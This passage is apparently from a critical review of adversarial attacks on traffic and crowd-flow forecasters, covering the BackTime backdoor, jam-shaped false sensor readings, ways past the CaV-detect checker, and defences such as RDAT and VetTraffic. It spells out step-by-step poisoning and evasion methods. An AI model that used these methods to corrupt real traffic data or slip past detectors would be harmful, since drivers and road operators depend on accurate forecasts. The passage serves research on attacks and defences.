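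The shortcut also fails when the operator restricts the model. If $w$ can't go below zero, an attacker in the two-example case reaches that limit by raising the figure 16 km/h. Raising it further changes nothing, while lowering it increases $w$ by 0.05 per km/h, so there is no single gradient at that point. *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses semi-derivatives, which give a separate rate of change for each direction, and applies the method to two traffic models that use data from moving vehicles or phones. The 2025 work demonstrates the method on a lane-change detector and proves that the attacker can steer a model to any attainable target.

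That proof assumes that the attacker has the model and all its training data, and that training has a locally unique solution. Neural forecasters don't meet the last condition, because their trained parameters depend on random initial values. $H$ is also far too large to use directly, with 90 billion entries for a network of 300,000 parameters. Attacks on neural forecasters therefore use a rougher approximation, in which the attacker alternates between updating a surrogate model and improving the false data.

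### A trigger for a chosen forecast

A backdoored model makes normal forecasts until its input contains a planted pattern, the trigger, and then produces a forecast that the attacker has chosen. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, describe what they believe is the first such attack on models that forecast several series together. Their trigger lasts four readings, or 20 minutes of traffic data, and the chosen forecast covers the next seven, or 35 minutes. The attacker creates the poisoned dataset as follows:

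1. Train an ordinary forecaster and select the 3% of time steps where its forecasts are worst. When Lin and colleagues sorted time steps into ten groups by forecast error and poisoned each group in turn, the groups with larger errors were easier to poison.
2. Choose the target sensors, 30% of the network, and compute links between those whose traffic follows similar long-term patterns.
3. Feed the six readings before each trigger into a small graph neural network, the trigger generator, which returns four values for each target sensor. A squashing function keeps them within 0.2 standard deviations of zero.
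4. Replace the next four readings with the last true reading plus these values, and the following seven with the last true reading plus the target pattern.
5. Train the surrogate on the altered data for a while. Then hold it fixed and adjust the generator so that the surrogate's forecasts come closer to the target pattern. Repeat from step 3.

A penalty keeps the sum of the four trigger values near zero, so the trigger goes up and down like ordinary noise. Without the squashing function, the generator tended to produce large triggers, which are easier for a forecaster to learn but also easier to notice.

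Step 5 simplifies the two-level problem considerably by holding the surrogate fixed. The gradient then measures how a different trigger would change the current model's forecast, but not how it would change what the model learns. The attack accounts for that effect only when it retrains the surrogate.

The trigger is better suited to live use than most of the evasion attacks. Its four values depend only on earlier readings, so the attacker can compute them all before sending the first and never has to change a reading the operator already has. Planting the backdoor is harder with a live feed than with a stored archive, because the attacker needs to know what traffic did next to find the time steps with the worst forecasts.

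The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is also less strict than it sounds, because it is measured from the last true reading and not from the traffic that followed. Suppose a sensor counts 200 vehicles in five minutes and the standard deviation is 100. The trigger readings then lie between 180 and 220, and the target pattern, limited to 0.4 standard deviations, between 160 and 240. If the real count climbs to 300 in that time, the poisoned record is wrong by at least 60 vehicles. Errors this large may be common, since the attacker picks moments that are hard to forecast, when traffic is often changing abruptly.

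The 3% figure also understates how much data is altered. Each selected time step involves 11 altered readings per target sensor, so if the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover 33% of the training period. With 30% of the sensors targeted, that is almost 10% of all readings. The hardest moments probably cluster together, which would make the stretches overlap and reduce the total. Lin and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they halved the share of time steps to 1.5%.

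### Clean and triggered forecasts

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of Californian traffic counts: PEMS03 with 358 sensors, PEMS04 with 307 and PEMS08 with 170. They attacked TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer, which are general time-series models that don't use a road graph. In the table, the clean error is the MAE on untouched inputs. The distance to the target is the average gap between the forecast and the pattern the attacker wants, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. All figures are averages over three runs and appear to be in vehicles per five minutes. The random trigger is a fixed sequence of random values within the same limit.

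| Data and forecaster | Clean error: ordinary training | Clean error: BackTime | Distance to target: ordinary training | Distance to target: random trigger | Distance to target: BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, TimesNet | 20.00 | 21.23 | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| PEMS03, FEDformer | 15.78 | 16.34 | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| PEMS03, Autoformer | 16.03 | 17.12 | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
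| PEMS04, TimesNet | 22.95 | 24.43 | 51.43 | 46.27 | 25.66 |
| PEMS04, FEDformer | 28.83 | 21.51 | 44.75 | 16.67 | 25.92 |
| PEMS04, Autoformer | 21.24 | 21.86 | 44.28 | 27.08 | 26.94 |
| PEMS08, TimesNet | 21.66 | 23.17 | 55.66 | 39.18 | 27.60 |
| PEMS08, FEDformer | 17.87 | 17.70 | 27.83 | 31.35 | 16.59 |
| PEMS08, Autoformer | 18.38 | 18.13 | 38.48 | 33.54 | 20.24 |

Averaged over the three models, the backdoor reduces the distance between the forecasts and the target pattern by 51% on PEMS03, 44% on PEMS04 and 47% on PEMS08. Lin and colleagues give 52.64% for PEMS08, which doesn't match their table. The clean error rises by at most 7%, which an operator could easily attribute to a change in traffic. The only large change in clean error is a fall of a quarter for FEDformer on PEMS04. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model that much, so training on the unpoisoned data probably went badly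 in that case.

It's less clear how much of the effect comes from poisoning. The figures for ordinary training use inputs without a trigger, but the trigger replaces the last 20 minutes of traffic with nearly constant readings. Even an unpoisoned forecaster might then predict little change, and the target pattern never moves far from the last true reading. A fair comparison would test an unpoisoned model on triggered inputs, which Lin and colleagues don't report.

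A carefully generated trigger isn't always necessary. On PEMS04, the random trigger works much better than BackTime's against FEDformer, even though the attacker used FEDformer as the surrogate to compute BackTime's triggers. Against Autoformer, a trigger from a model that runs the series backwards in time also beats BackTime, reaching 24.43, although that method may exceed the size limit. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that BackTime beats every alternative on PEMS04.

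The table shows how much the attacker controlled the forecast, not how much harm drivers would suffer. In the example with 200 vehicles, the attacker could add at most 40 to the forecast, far too few to create a false jam. A bigger target pattern would do more harm but would also be easier to spot in the training data. The attacker also has to send the trigger from 30% of the sensors, or 107 on PEMS03, and Zhang considers control of even 20% implausible.

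Later backdoors extend the period the attacker can control. *BadTime* (2025) targets forecasts up to 720 steps ahead, compared with 12 for BackTime. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a delay can separate the trigger from the altered forecast, so an operator who investigates a strange forecast might find nothing odd in the readings just before it. Its attack error on weather data averaged 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime in the same test.

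### Poison computed on another model

An attacker rarely knows which architecture the operator will train. BackTime computes all its triggers on FEDformer, so its results on other models give some idea of how much this matters. On PEMS03 and PEMS08, the forecasts come closest to the attacker's target on FEDformer itself, followed by Autoformer, also a transformer, and then TimesNet, which is convolutional. On PEMS04, the three are almost equal. The backdoor therefore still works when the architecture changes, though these three models may resemble one another more than they resemble DCRNN or Graph WaveNet.

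In *Transferability in data poisoning attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models* (2025), Xin Wang, Feilong Wang, Yuan Hong and Xuegang Ban study whether poisoning transfers from one traffic model to another. Zhang credits them with showing that it does, across architectures and without access to the victim model. But Zhang cites the result as evidence that false inputs computed on a surrogate model also fool a trained forecaster, which is evasion. Their research group uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack. Its 2024 work includes data used for real-time decisions in the definition, and its 2025 work on model-targeted attacks lists the attacks of Liu, Liu and Jiang and of Zhu and colleagues as poisoning, although both alter live readings. The reported transfer is therefore weak evidence that attacks on training data transfer.

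Research on classifiers suggests that transfer depends on how closely the surrogate matches the victim. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, reports that attacks work better when the two models are similarly complex. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, found that earlier poisoning attacks on image models were much less effective when the victim used a different learning algorithm. Traffic forecasters differ in architecture, but most learn by reducing their forecast error on recorded traffic. Poison may therefore transfer between them more easily than in those image tests.

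### Cleaning the data before training

Lin and colleagues tested whether an operator could find the poisoned records by running two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, on the training data. They had first trained both detectors on a clean part of each dataset. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned stretch as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the three traffic datasets, GDN scored between 0.53 and 0.54 and USAD between 0.50 and 0.52. USAD flagged none of the poisoned stretches in two of the three datasets.

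These detectors look for unusual readings, and BackTime may make the data look more normal by replacing abrupt changes in traffic with small fluctuations around the last reading. But the attack leaves another trace, because the same seven-step pattern follows every trigger at every target sensor. On PEMS03, the pattern has about 470 starting points at 107 sensors. A search for shapes that recur too exactly, at many sensors at once, might find it even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Lin and colleagues didn't try this, and they didn't test whether retraining without suspicious records, or further training on trusted data, would remove the backdoor.

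Another common way to clean data is to discard the examples that a trained model fits worst. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested text classifiers against attacks designed to survive such filters. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim model, one attack produced a test error of 22.5% on a set of emails after 27 seconds of computation. The filter based on the model's loss worked better against the attacks when the attacker was wrong about the victim's loss function or training algorithm.

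Against BackTime, such a filter could remove the wrong records. On PEMS03, the poisoned FEDformer has an average error of 14.05 vehicles on the planted pattern and 16.34 on real traffic. If errors on the training data differ in the same way, the filter would tend to discard real traffic first, especially accidents and other rare events that are most important for training the forecaster.

Comparing the data with a trusted second source has had more success. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, a University of Washington dissertation, used secure data from roadside equipment to check data from vehicles. Its detector, an Isolation Forest, splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits. It was effective against falsified GPS positions and against attacks on models that estimate queue lengths. Wang, Wang and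 Ban (2024) extend the approach to traffic estimation and prediction in *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*.

The forecasters in this literature mostly learn from roadside sensors, which this defence assumes are secure. An operator could instead use speeds from phones to check the sensors, provided the attacker doesn't control both. Against BackTime, this check would be most useful at the moments the attacker prefers, when real traffic changes sharply but the poisoned record stays almost flat.

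## Attacks limited to plausible readings, 2023–2026

Zhang considers most of the attacks on live readings between 2021 and 2023 unrealistic in two ways. The attacker controls more sensors than anyone could easily reach, and tries only to raise the average error across a whole network, while someone with a motive would more likely want to change the forecast for one road. In a July 2026 preprint, Zhang tested attacks on stretches of five connected sensors, using false readings that imitate a traffic jam. On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet's average error on such a stretch reached 41.1 mph, and RDAT reduced it only to 39.7 mph. RDAT did much better on some other forecasters and made a few worse.

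### Falsified traffic data in practice

In 2020, Weckert used 99 phones to fool Google Maps, a working service. It estimates congestion from the number and speed of phones on a street, according to NDTV. Drivers can be diverted when a street turns red on the map, as the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* citation notes, but it is unclear how many Weckert diverted. Google replied good-humouredly that it can tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but can't yet identify wagons, Android Authority (2020) reported.

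A single vehicle may be enough to disrupt a traffic signal. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times the lights using the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast. A digital signature on each message verifies the sender but not the reported position. In road tests, the system had cut total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false data from one vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%, making it 23.4% higher than without the system.

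Two weaknesses made this attack possible. The roadside computer was too slow to plan many signal changes ahead, so the last vehicle to arrive could determine the whole plan. As long as many cars lack transmitters, the system must also estimate their positions from the few that have them, and false data distorts the estimate. When Chen and colleagues simulated the attack at a real intersection, using an hour of traffic filmed there, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

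Zhang overstates both cases by citing them as evidence that false data has already made signal control cause congestion. Weckert's phones changed a map, and Chen and colleagues' jams happened in a simulator. Zhang also writes that electromagnetic interference could make a road loop register or miss a vehicle, but the titles of the three works cited for this refer to sensor systems in general, temperature controls and analogue sensors, not to road loops. The evidence is therefore better for phone data than for loops, although METR-LA, one of the main test datasets, comes from loops.

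### Two rules for crowd counts

False data is easier to reject if it breaks a rule that real data always obeys. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, found two such rules for the data used to forecast how many people move around a city. Their dataset records how many devices enter and leave each of 1,024 squares in Beijing every half hour. Each square is about a kilometre across.

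The first rule, consistency, is that a count can't change after the system has received it. If the model's input at 9:00 shows 200 arrivals in a square at 8:30, the input at 9:30 must show the same 200 for 8:30. Standard attacks break this rule because they compute new changes for every input window. The 2022 attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang also breaks it, since one reading can take up to 12 false values.

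The second rule, validity, is that everyone who enters a square must have left another one nearby. If $A(p)$ is the set of 24 squares within two steps of square $p$, then

$$x^{\text{in}}_p \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} x^{\text{out}}_q \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^{\text{out}}_p \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} x^{\text{in}}_q$$

PGD changes arrivals and departures separately, so it can report five arrivals in a square when only three people left the squares around it.

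Ali and colleagues built a checker that rejects any input that breaks either rule. It caught every standard attack and wrongly rejected at most 0.5% of real inputs. The consistency check alone caught every attack, but an operator who stores each count once and builds the input windows from that store doesn't need it, because they never receive two versions of the same count. The result mainly confirms that the standard attacks require an attacker who can rewrite the operator's records.

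### An attack that obeys the rules

Knowing about the checker didn't help an attacker who recomputed the changes for every window. When Ali and colleagues added a heavy penalty for breaking the rules, the attack could no longer move the forecasts noticeably. It worked again when they switched to a universal perturbation, which adds the same change at every time step and in every window, so it is always consistent. Usually, about 80% to 100% of these attacked inputs passed the checker, although far fewer did with the single-step gradient-sign attack at the largest perturbation budget.

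Their own attack, CVPR, builds the validity rule into the false data instead of penalising violations. The attacker chooses only the false arrivals in each square. Learned shares then divide those arrivals among the 24 surrounding squares, where they are added as departures. For example, ten extra arrivals might become six extra departures from the square to the west and four from the one to the north. If the attacker only adds people, both inequalities still hold. More than 99.7% of CVPR's inputs passed the checker, and CVPR generally moved the forecasts closer to the attacker's target than the other attacks adapted to pass it did.

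An attacker without access to the operator's computers would have to move real devices around the city, which could raise the counts but not lower them. Ali and colleagues conclude that this would take an impractical number of devices, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They score an attack by its distance from the attacker's target, so a lower score means a more successful attack. They report notably lower scores for the physical attack than for the digital one, yet conclude that it is harder.

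Arithmetic supports the conclusion better. The largest perturbation budget in the digital tests allows 100 extra arrivals per square, or 102,400 across the city every half hour. The physical tests allowed between 500 and 15,000 devices. But this attacker wants to change the forecast for all of Beijing, while Weckert needed only 99 phones to turn a single street red on Google Maps.

### Five limits on the attacker

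Zhang proposes that tests of traffic forecasters should limit the attacker in five ways:

1. The attacker doesn't have the operator's model, and must train a surrogate on public data or send a limited number of queries.
2. The attacker can falsify readings only at a few sensors.
3. The attacker sees the readings of only some sensors and has to estimate the rest.
4. The attacker wants to change the forecasts for a particular place, for example to make a rival route look slow or to clear traffic from a road.
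5. A false reading must lie within the range that the sensor can report, and must fit the readings around it and before it.

The fourth limit changes the score as well as the attack. Zhang averages the error over only the sensors in the target corridor $T$, a short connected stretch of road, instead of using the network-wide MAE.

A network-wide average can hide a severe local attack. If the error at five of PEMS-BAY's 325 sensors rises from 1.9 to 6.1 mph and nothing else changes, the network's MAE rises by less than 0.07 mph. Zhang reports that the network-wide error barely moves, but gives no figures. That is plausible for an attack of this size, but less so for the strongest ones. An error of 41.1 mph at five sensors would add 0.6 mph to a clean average of about 2 mph, a rise of nearly a third. An operator who compared each hour's forecasts with actual speeds might well notice that rise,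 though a monthly average would hide a brief attack.

### Filling in the sensors the attacker can't see

An attacker who sees only part of the network still has to feed the surrogate a complete set of readings. Zhang's simpler method chooses the missing values so that linked sensors differ as little as possible:

$$\min_Z \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,(Z_i - Z_j)^2$$

The sum runs over the links, and the readings that the attacker can see stay fixed. Each missing value then equals the weighted average of its neighbours. In the row of three sensors, if A reports 60 km/h and C reports 40, the estimate for B is 50, assuming equal link weights. The method can't detect a jam that affects only unseen sensors, so the estimate for B would still be 50 even if traffic there were moving at 20 km/h.

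Zhang also tried a graph neural network trained to fill gaps by predicting hidden readings from the rest. It was no better than averaging neighbouring sensors' readings on the speed datasets, where sensors are close together, and helped most when the attacker could see few sensors.

The attacker then uses the surrogate to compute the false readings. Zhang says combining several surrogates gives a better direction for changing the readings.

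### False readings in the shape of a jam

Zhang calls the earlier attacks, which cap each change at $\varepsilon$, norm-bounded. The main attack in the preprint, which Zhang calls physics-aware, replaces the cap with three penalties. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i \in T} \ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta)_i,\; y^{\text{jam}}\big) + \lambda_1 \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}}(X+\delta) + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}(X+\delta)$$

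where $y^{\text{jam}}$ is a low speed that the attacker wants the model to predict for the corridor. Because the attacker chooses this value, the attack doesn't need the true future. The first penalty adds up the sizes of all the changes, which discourages altering more readings than necessary. The other two measure disagreement with neighbouring sensors and abrupt changes over time:

$$R_{\text{sp}}(Z) = \sum_i \big|Z_i - \bar{Z}_{\text{neighbours of } i}\big|, \qquad R_{\text{tm}}(Z) = \sum_{i,t} \big|Z_{i,t} - 2Z_{i,t-1} + Z_{i,t-2}\big|$$

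The weights are 0.02 for size, 1.0 for disagreement and 0.3 for abruptness, and the attack takes 40 steps.

Suppose the three sensors all read 60 km/h and the attacker lowers B alone to 30. Each sensor then differs from the average of its neighbours by 30, so the disagreement is 90 and the two penalties total 0.02 × 30 + 90 = 90.6. Lowering all three sensors to 30 changes three times as much data but removes the disagreement, so the penalties fall to 0.02 × 90 = 1.8. The attacker therefore does better by lowering the readings along the whole stretch. The penalty for abruptness works similarly over time. Before weighting, a sensor that reports 60, 60, 30, 30 has a penalty of 60, while one that reports 60, 60, 50, 40, 30, 30 has a penalty of 20.

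The attacker also falsifies the sensors directly linked to the corridor, which Zhang calls the halo, to keep the jam's edges smooth, so the attack needs more than five sensors. Zhang doesn't give the number, but in the versions of METR-LA and PEMS-BAY that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, a sensor has about seven links. A halo around five connected sensors could therefore contain up to 27 others, and the attacker would control up to 32 sensors. That is 10% of PEMS-BAY, the same share that Liu, Liu and Jiang allowed. The true figure is probably well below that because adjacent sensors share neighbours.

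The penalties make the false readings smooth but don't guarantee that real traffic could produce them. Real jams spread against the direction of traffic, but the formula doesn't require false jams to do so. It also has no equivalent of Ali and colleagues' rule that arrivals must come from somewhere. Zhang lists a limit on the range of a reading among the attacker's constraints, but the formula doesn't include one. It also doesn't link the false readings in one window to those in the next.

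Requiring realism usually weakens an attack. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) tested models that predict where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go, and found that keeping the false trajectories physically possible can greatly reduce the errors they cause. Zhang's attack, however, mostly becomes stronger, probably because removing the cap strengthens it more than the penalties weaken it.

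### Errors on five-sensor corridors

Zhang tested Graph WaveNet, STGCN and DCRNN along with STTN and STAGGCN, which both use attention across sensors and time. The norm-bounded attack had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and took 30 steps. The table gives the MAE over the corridor, in mph for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. The last two columns show the results of the jam-shaped attack on undefended models and on models trained with RDAT.

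| Forecaster and data | Clean | Norm-bounded attack | Jam-shaped attack | Jam-shaped attack, RDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 4.0 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.9 | 6.1 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 61.5 | 77.2 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 5.9 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 8.2 | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 7.1 | 90.5 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
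| DCRNN, METR-LA | 3.8 | 26.4 | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 2.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 48.7 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 152.7 | 102.5 | 74.7 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 4.7 | 10.3 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 20.4 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 6.5 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 13.6 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 6.5 | 14.4 | 105.0 | 97.2 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 72.0 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 6.3 | 85.1 | 137.2 | 145.0 |

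The norm-bounded attack roughly doubles Graph WaveNet's error on METR-LA but raises DCRNN's sevenfold. DCRNN is also the most vulnerable model on the other two datasets. Its decoder uses each forecast as input to the next, so an early error can grow over the hour.

The jam-shaped attack causes larger errors in 13 of the 15 cases. The exceptions are STGCN and DCRNN on PeMS-D4, where the norm-bounded attack does about 40% to 50% more damage. That dataset records vehicle counts, and a low count can mean either a jam or an empty road, so it is less clear there what a false jam should look like.

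Some of the errors are larger than any physically possible forecast could produce. STAGGCN's average error on METR-LA is 105 mph, and since the attacker is trying to lower the predicted speeds, many of them must be far below zero. Replacing negative speeds with zero would limit each error to the true speed, perhaps 65 mph on a clear freeway. The forecasts would still be useless, but the ranking of the models might change.

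The jam-shaped results can't be compared with those of 2021 to 2023, because the attack has no limit on the size of a change and Zhang measures the error only at the corridor. The norm-bounded results are also less comparable than they look. In Zhang's test, Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY rises to 6.1 mph, almost exactly what Liu, Liu and Jiang reported with the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.5. But their figure is an average over all 325 sensors, most of them unaltered, while Zhang's covers only sensors on the attacked corridor, so the 2022 attack must have moved the forecasts at the altered sensors much further. Zhang also doesn't state the scale of $\varepsilon$. A value of 0.5 would be a far smaller change if it meant half a standard deviation than if it meant half the full range of speeds.

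### Whether RDAT is "nearly useless"

Zhang concludes that RDAT is "nearly useless" against the jam-shaped attack and often increases the error on PeMS-D4. RDAT lowers the error in ten of the 15 cases and raises it in five, with a median reduction of about 6%. Zhang's description is fair for Graph WaveNet, STGCN and STAGGCN, because RDAT never reduces their errors by more than 8% and raises Graph WaveNet's error on PeMS-D4 by a quarter.

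RDAT does help the other two forecasters. DCRNN's error falls by between 14% and 27%. STTN's error halves on PEMS-BAY and falls from 36.9 to 13.6 vehicles on PeMS-D4, lower even than the 17.5 that Zhang got by training STTN on the jam-shaped attack itself. The remaining errors are still large. The best result for speeds under RDAT is an error of 20.4 mph, ten times STTN's clean error on PEMS-BAY. An operator couldn't rely on RDAT against this attack, but with STTN it is much better than no defence.

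Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhang repeated the tests with different random seeds in only three cases, all to check a different defence. In 2023, the error of an RDAT-trained STGCN on PeMS-D4 had a standard deviation of about 10 vehicles across training runs, so the change from 64.8 to 65.9 is too small to distinguish from random variation.

According to Zhang, RDAT fails because a model can't learn to reject a false jam without also rejecting real ones. This is probably part of the explanation, because RDAT trains a model on false readings that don't match those of nearby sensors. When the nearby readings are false too, the model has no reliable comparison. But the jam-shaped attack also differs from RDAT's training attacks in the size of the changes, the number of steps and the grouping of the altered sensors. To isolate the effect of the shape, Zhang would need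 to run the attack with the old cap, or a capped attack without the penalties on the corridor and its halo. One freeway case suggests that size isn't the only factor, because false readings only 10 mph too low made an undefended Graph WaveNet predict a jam.

Zhang's broader claim is that adversarial training protects only against the kind of attack used in training. To support it, Zhang would also need to show that the same RDAT models resist the norm-bounded attack on the same corridors. Zhang says they do but doesn't give the figures.

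### Attacks computed on another model

Zhang tested attacks made without access to the operator's model by using each of the five forecasters as a surrogate for each of the others on all three datasets. Attacks computed on every surrogate raised the corridor error, though by less than attacks computed on the target model itself. The effect was largest on PeMS-D4 and on DCRNN. The attack worked about as well when the attacker interpolated the readings of unseen sensors as when the attacker could see every sensor.

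Zhang concludes from this that the quality of the filled-in readings limits the attacker more than not having the model does. The results seem to support the opposite. If interpolated readings work as well as real ones, missing readings do little to weaken the attack, while using a surrogate clearly reduces the damage. In another test, the damage grew with the share of sensors the attacker could see, which does support Zhang.

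The transfer tests appear to use the norm-bounded attack. The tests against RDAT use the jam-shaped attack, but give the attacker full access to the model. Zhang sensibly chose this to avoid overstating how well the defences work, but as a result the largest errors come from an attacker who ignores the first of the five limits. It is still unknown how much damage a false jam would do if it were computed on a surrogate model.

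### Whether the choice of sensors matters

Zhang also compared four ways of choosing five sensors to attack. Saliency here means the average absolute loss gradient at a sensor. Using absolute values avoids discarding readings that the attacker should lower. The corridor method starts from one sensor and follows the strongest links to four more. The figures are MAEs under attack, in mph.

| How the attacker picks sensors | Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, METR-LA | STGCN, PEMS-BAY |
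|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |
| Corridor | 8.0 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 |
| Saliency | 8.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| Most links | 9.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 13.4 |

Choosing sensors by saliency does worse than choosing them at random in three of the four cases. Zhang concludes that keeping the model secret doesn't protect it, because ranking sensors by links usually works better than saliency and needs only a public road map.

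In 2021, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun found that the most-linked sensor was a poor target. Attacking it raised the error of STGCN, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet only about a third as much as attacking the sensor their search found. Attacking the sensor with the greatest total link weight was even less effective, raising STGCN's error by 3.2%.

Both results can be right because the attacks have different goals. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun looked for one sensor whose false readings would spoil forecasts across the network, and scored each sensor by how many forecasts it pushed more than 5 km/h from the truth. Zhang measured the error only at the five attacked sensors, where each forecast depends heavily on the sensor's own false reading.

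In the row of three sensors, a false drop of 15 km/h at A lowers the forecast there by 12 km/h and the other two forecasts by 3 km/h in total. The same drop at B lowers its own forecast by only 9 km/h but the other two by 6 km/h in total. A is therefore the better target for an attacker who wants to change the forecast at the altered sensor, and B is better for one who wants the damage to spread. The best targets in a real network may be different, but they can also depend on the attacker's goal.

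The number of sensors attacked may matter too. In a graph that links sensors by road distance, the sensors with the most links tend to be in dense clusters. Five false readings in the same cluster can reinforce one another, whereas a single one has little effect on its neighbours. The results for STGCN on METR-LA fit this idea, since all three methods that might pick neighbouring sensors did far more damage than random choice. The other three cases do not show this pattern.

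Zhang's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it measures each method's error on the five sensors that method chose. Busy junctions have many links and traffic that is hard to predict, so the most-linked sensors may have had larger errors before the attack. Zhang doesn't give these clean errors for each set of sensors. Except for STGCN on METR-LA, the best and worst methods differ by less than 2.5 mph, and differences in clean error could explain most of that gap.

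The choice should matter most when an attacker can't reach the sensors on the target road and must alter others instead. Zhang defines this case but gives no separate results for it. Because the attacker can't change the target sensor's own reading, success depends entirely on how much the model relies on nearby sensors. If the model learns its own links between sensors, a road map shows this reliance only roughly.

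## Detecting false readings, 2023–2026

Adversarial training leaves false readings in the input and trains the forecaster to tolerate them. A detector looks for false readings by checking whether any disagree with nearby sensors or with the way traffic normally changes. Ali and colleagues built one for crowd counts in 2023, then found attacks that usually evaded it. In July 2026, Zhang presented VetTraffic, which uses a detector to correct a traffic forecaster's input. Under the jam-shaped attack, VetTraffic had a lower error than a forecaster adversarially trained on that attack in 13 of 15 cases. Its errors were still several times the error on clean input, and longer attacks did more damage.

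In the row of three sensors, suppose B reports 30 km/h while A and C report 60. B is 30 km/h below the average of its neighbours, which looks suspicious. But B is the only neighbour of both A and C, so each of them also differs from its neighbour by 30 km/h. The detector has to attribute all three differences to one false reading. If the attacker makes all three sensors report 30 km/h, they agree, and the only traces left are at the ends of the false jam and in how quickly it appeared.

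### What the crowd-count checker lets through

CaV-detect, the checker by Ali and colleagues, rejects any input in which a past count has changed or a square's arrivals and departures don't fit those of the squares around it. Its false-alarm rate is at most 0.5%, which means no more than about one false alarm every four days with a new input every half hour.

The rule on arrivals and departures gives an attacker a lot of room. If 100 people enter and 100 leave every square, a single square could report 2,400 arrivals without breaking it. The published formula is looser still. For each square $p$ with surrounding squares $A(p)$, CaV-detect computes

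$$v^{\text{in}}_p = x^{\text{in}}_p - \sum_{q \in A(p)} x^{\text{out}}_q, \qquad v^{\text{out}}_p = x^{\text{out}}_p - \sum_{q \in A(p)} x^{\text{in}}_q$$

and rejects the input only if the sum of the two is positive. Suppose a square reports five arrivals when only three people left the squares around it, so $v^{\text{in}}$ is 2. If the square also reports no departures and its neighbours report ten arrivals, $v^{\text{out}}$ is −10. The sum is −8, and the impossible count passes. Checking the two values separately would be stricter, though it might also reject more real inputs.

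When Ali and colleagues penalised rule-breaking in attacks that recompute every window, the attacks barely changed the forecasts, but the penalty had a weight of ten billion. PGD follows only the sign of the combined gradient, so once an input breaks a rule, a penalty that large determines nearly every step. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a false value for each new count and keeping it in later windows, as Miermont and colleagues did in their attack on mobile networks. Such an attack could still respond to current conditions, but Ali and colleagues didn't test it.

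An attack that evades a detector may still do no damage. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found that about 30% of the attacks that evaded ILID, a detector for energy forecasters, did no meaningful harm to the forecasts. The forecast error that remains with a detector in place, which is the measure Zhang uses, is therefore a better measure than the number of attacks the detector misses.

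### How VetTraffic works

VetTraffic comes from a single-author preprint, and no replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Its detector starts from residuals, the gaps between a reading and what other readings suggest it should be:

$$r_{\text{down}} = X - P_{\text{down}}X, \qquad r_{\text{up}} = X - P_{\text{up}}X, \qquad r_{\text{time}} = X_t - 2X_{t-1} + X_{t-2}$$

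$P_{\text{down}}X$ and $P_{\text{up}}X$ are the average readings of the linked sensors downstream and upstream, respectively. The residual over time measures abrupt changes with the same expression the attacker uses to penalize them.

Comparing a sensor with its upstream and downstream neighbours separately helps distinguish a false reading from the front of a real jam. Suppose traffic passes sensors A, B and C in that order, and a bottleneck just past B has slowed traffic at A and B to 20 km/h while C reads 60. B matches A and is 40 km/h below C, which is normal at a bottleneck. If B falsely reads 20 while A and C both read 60, it is 40 km/h below both.

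A graph neural network combines the residuals of linked sensors and gives each sensor a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1. A second network, the adapter $a$, then changes the forecaster's input:

$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + a\big(X,\, s,\, PX,\, r_{\text{down}},\, r_{\text{up}}\big)$$

where $PX$ is the average of each sensor's neighbours. The weights in the adapter's last layer start at zero, so at first $a$ is zero and VetTraffic makes exactly the same forecasts as the forecaster alone.

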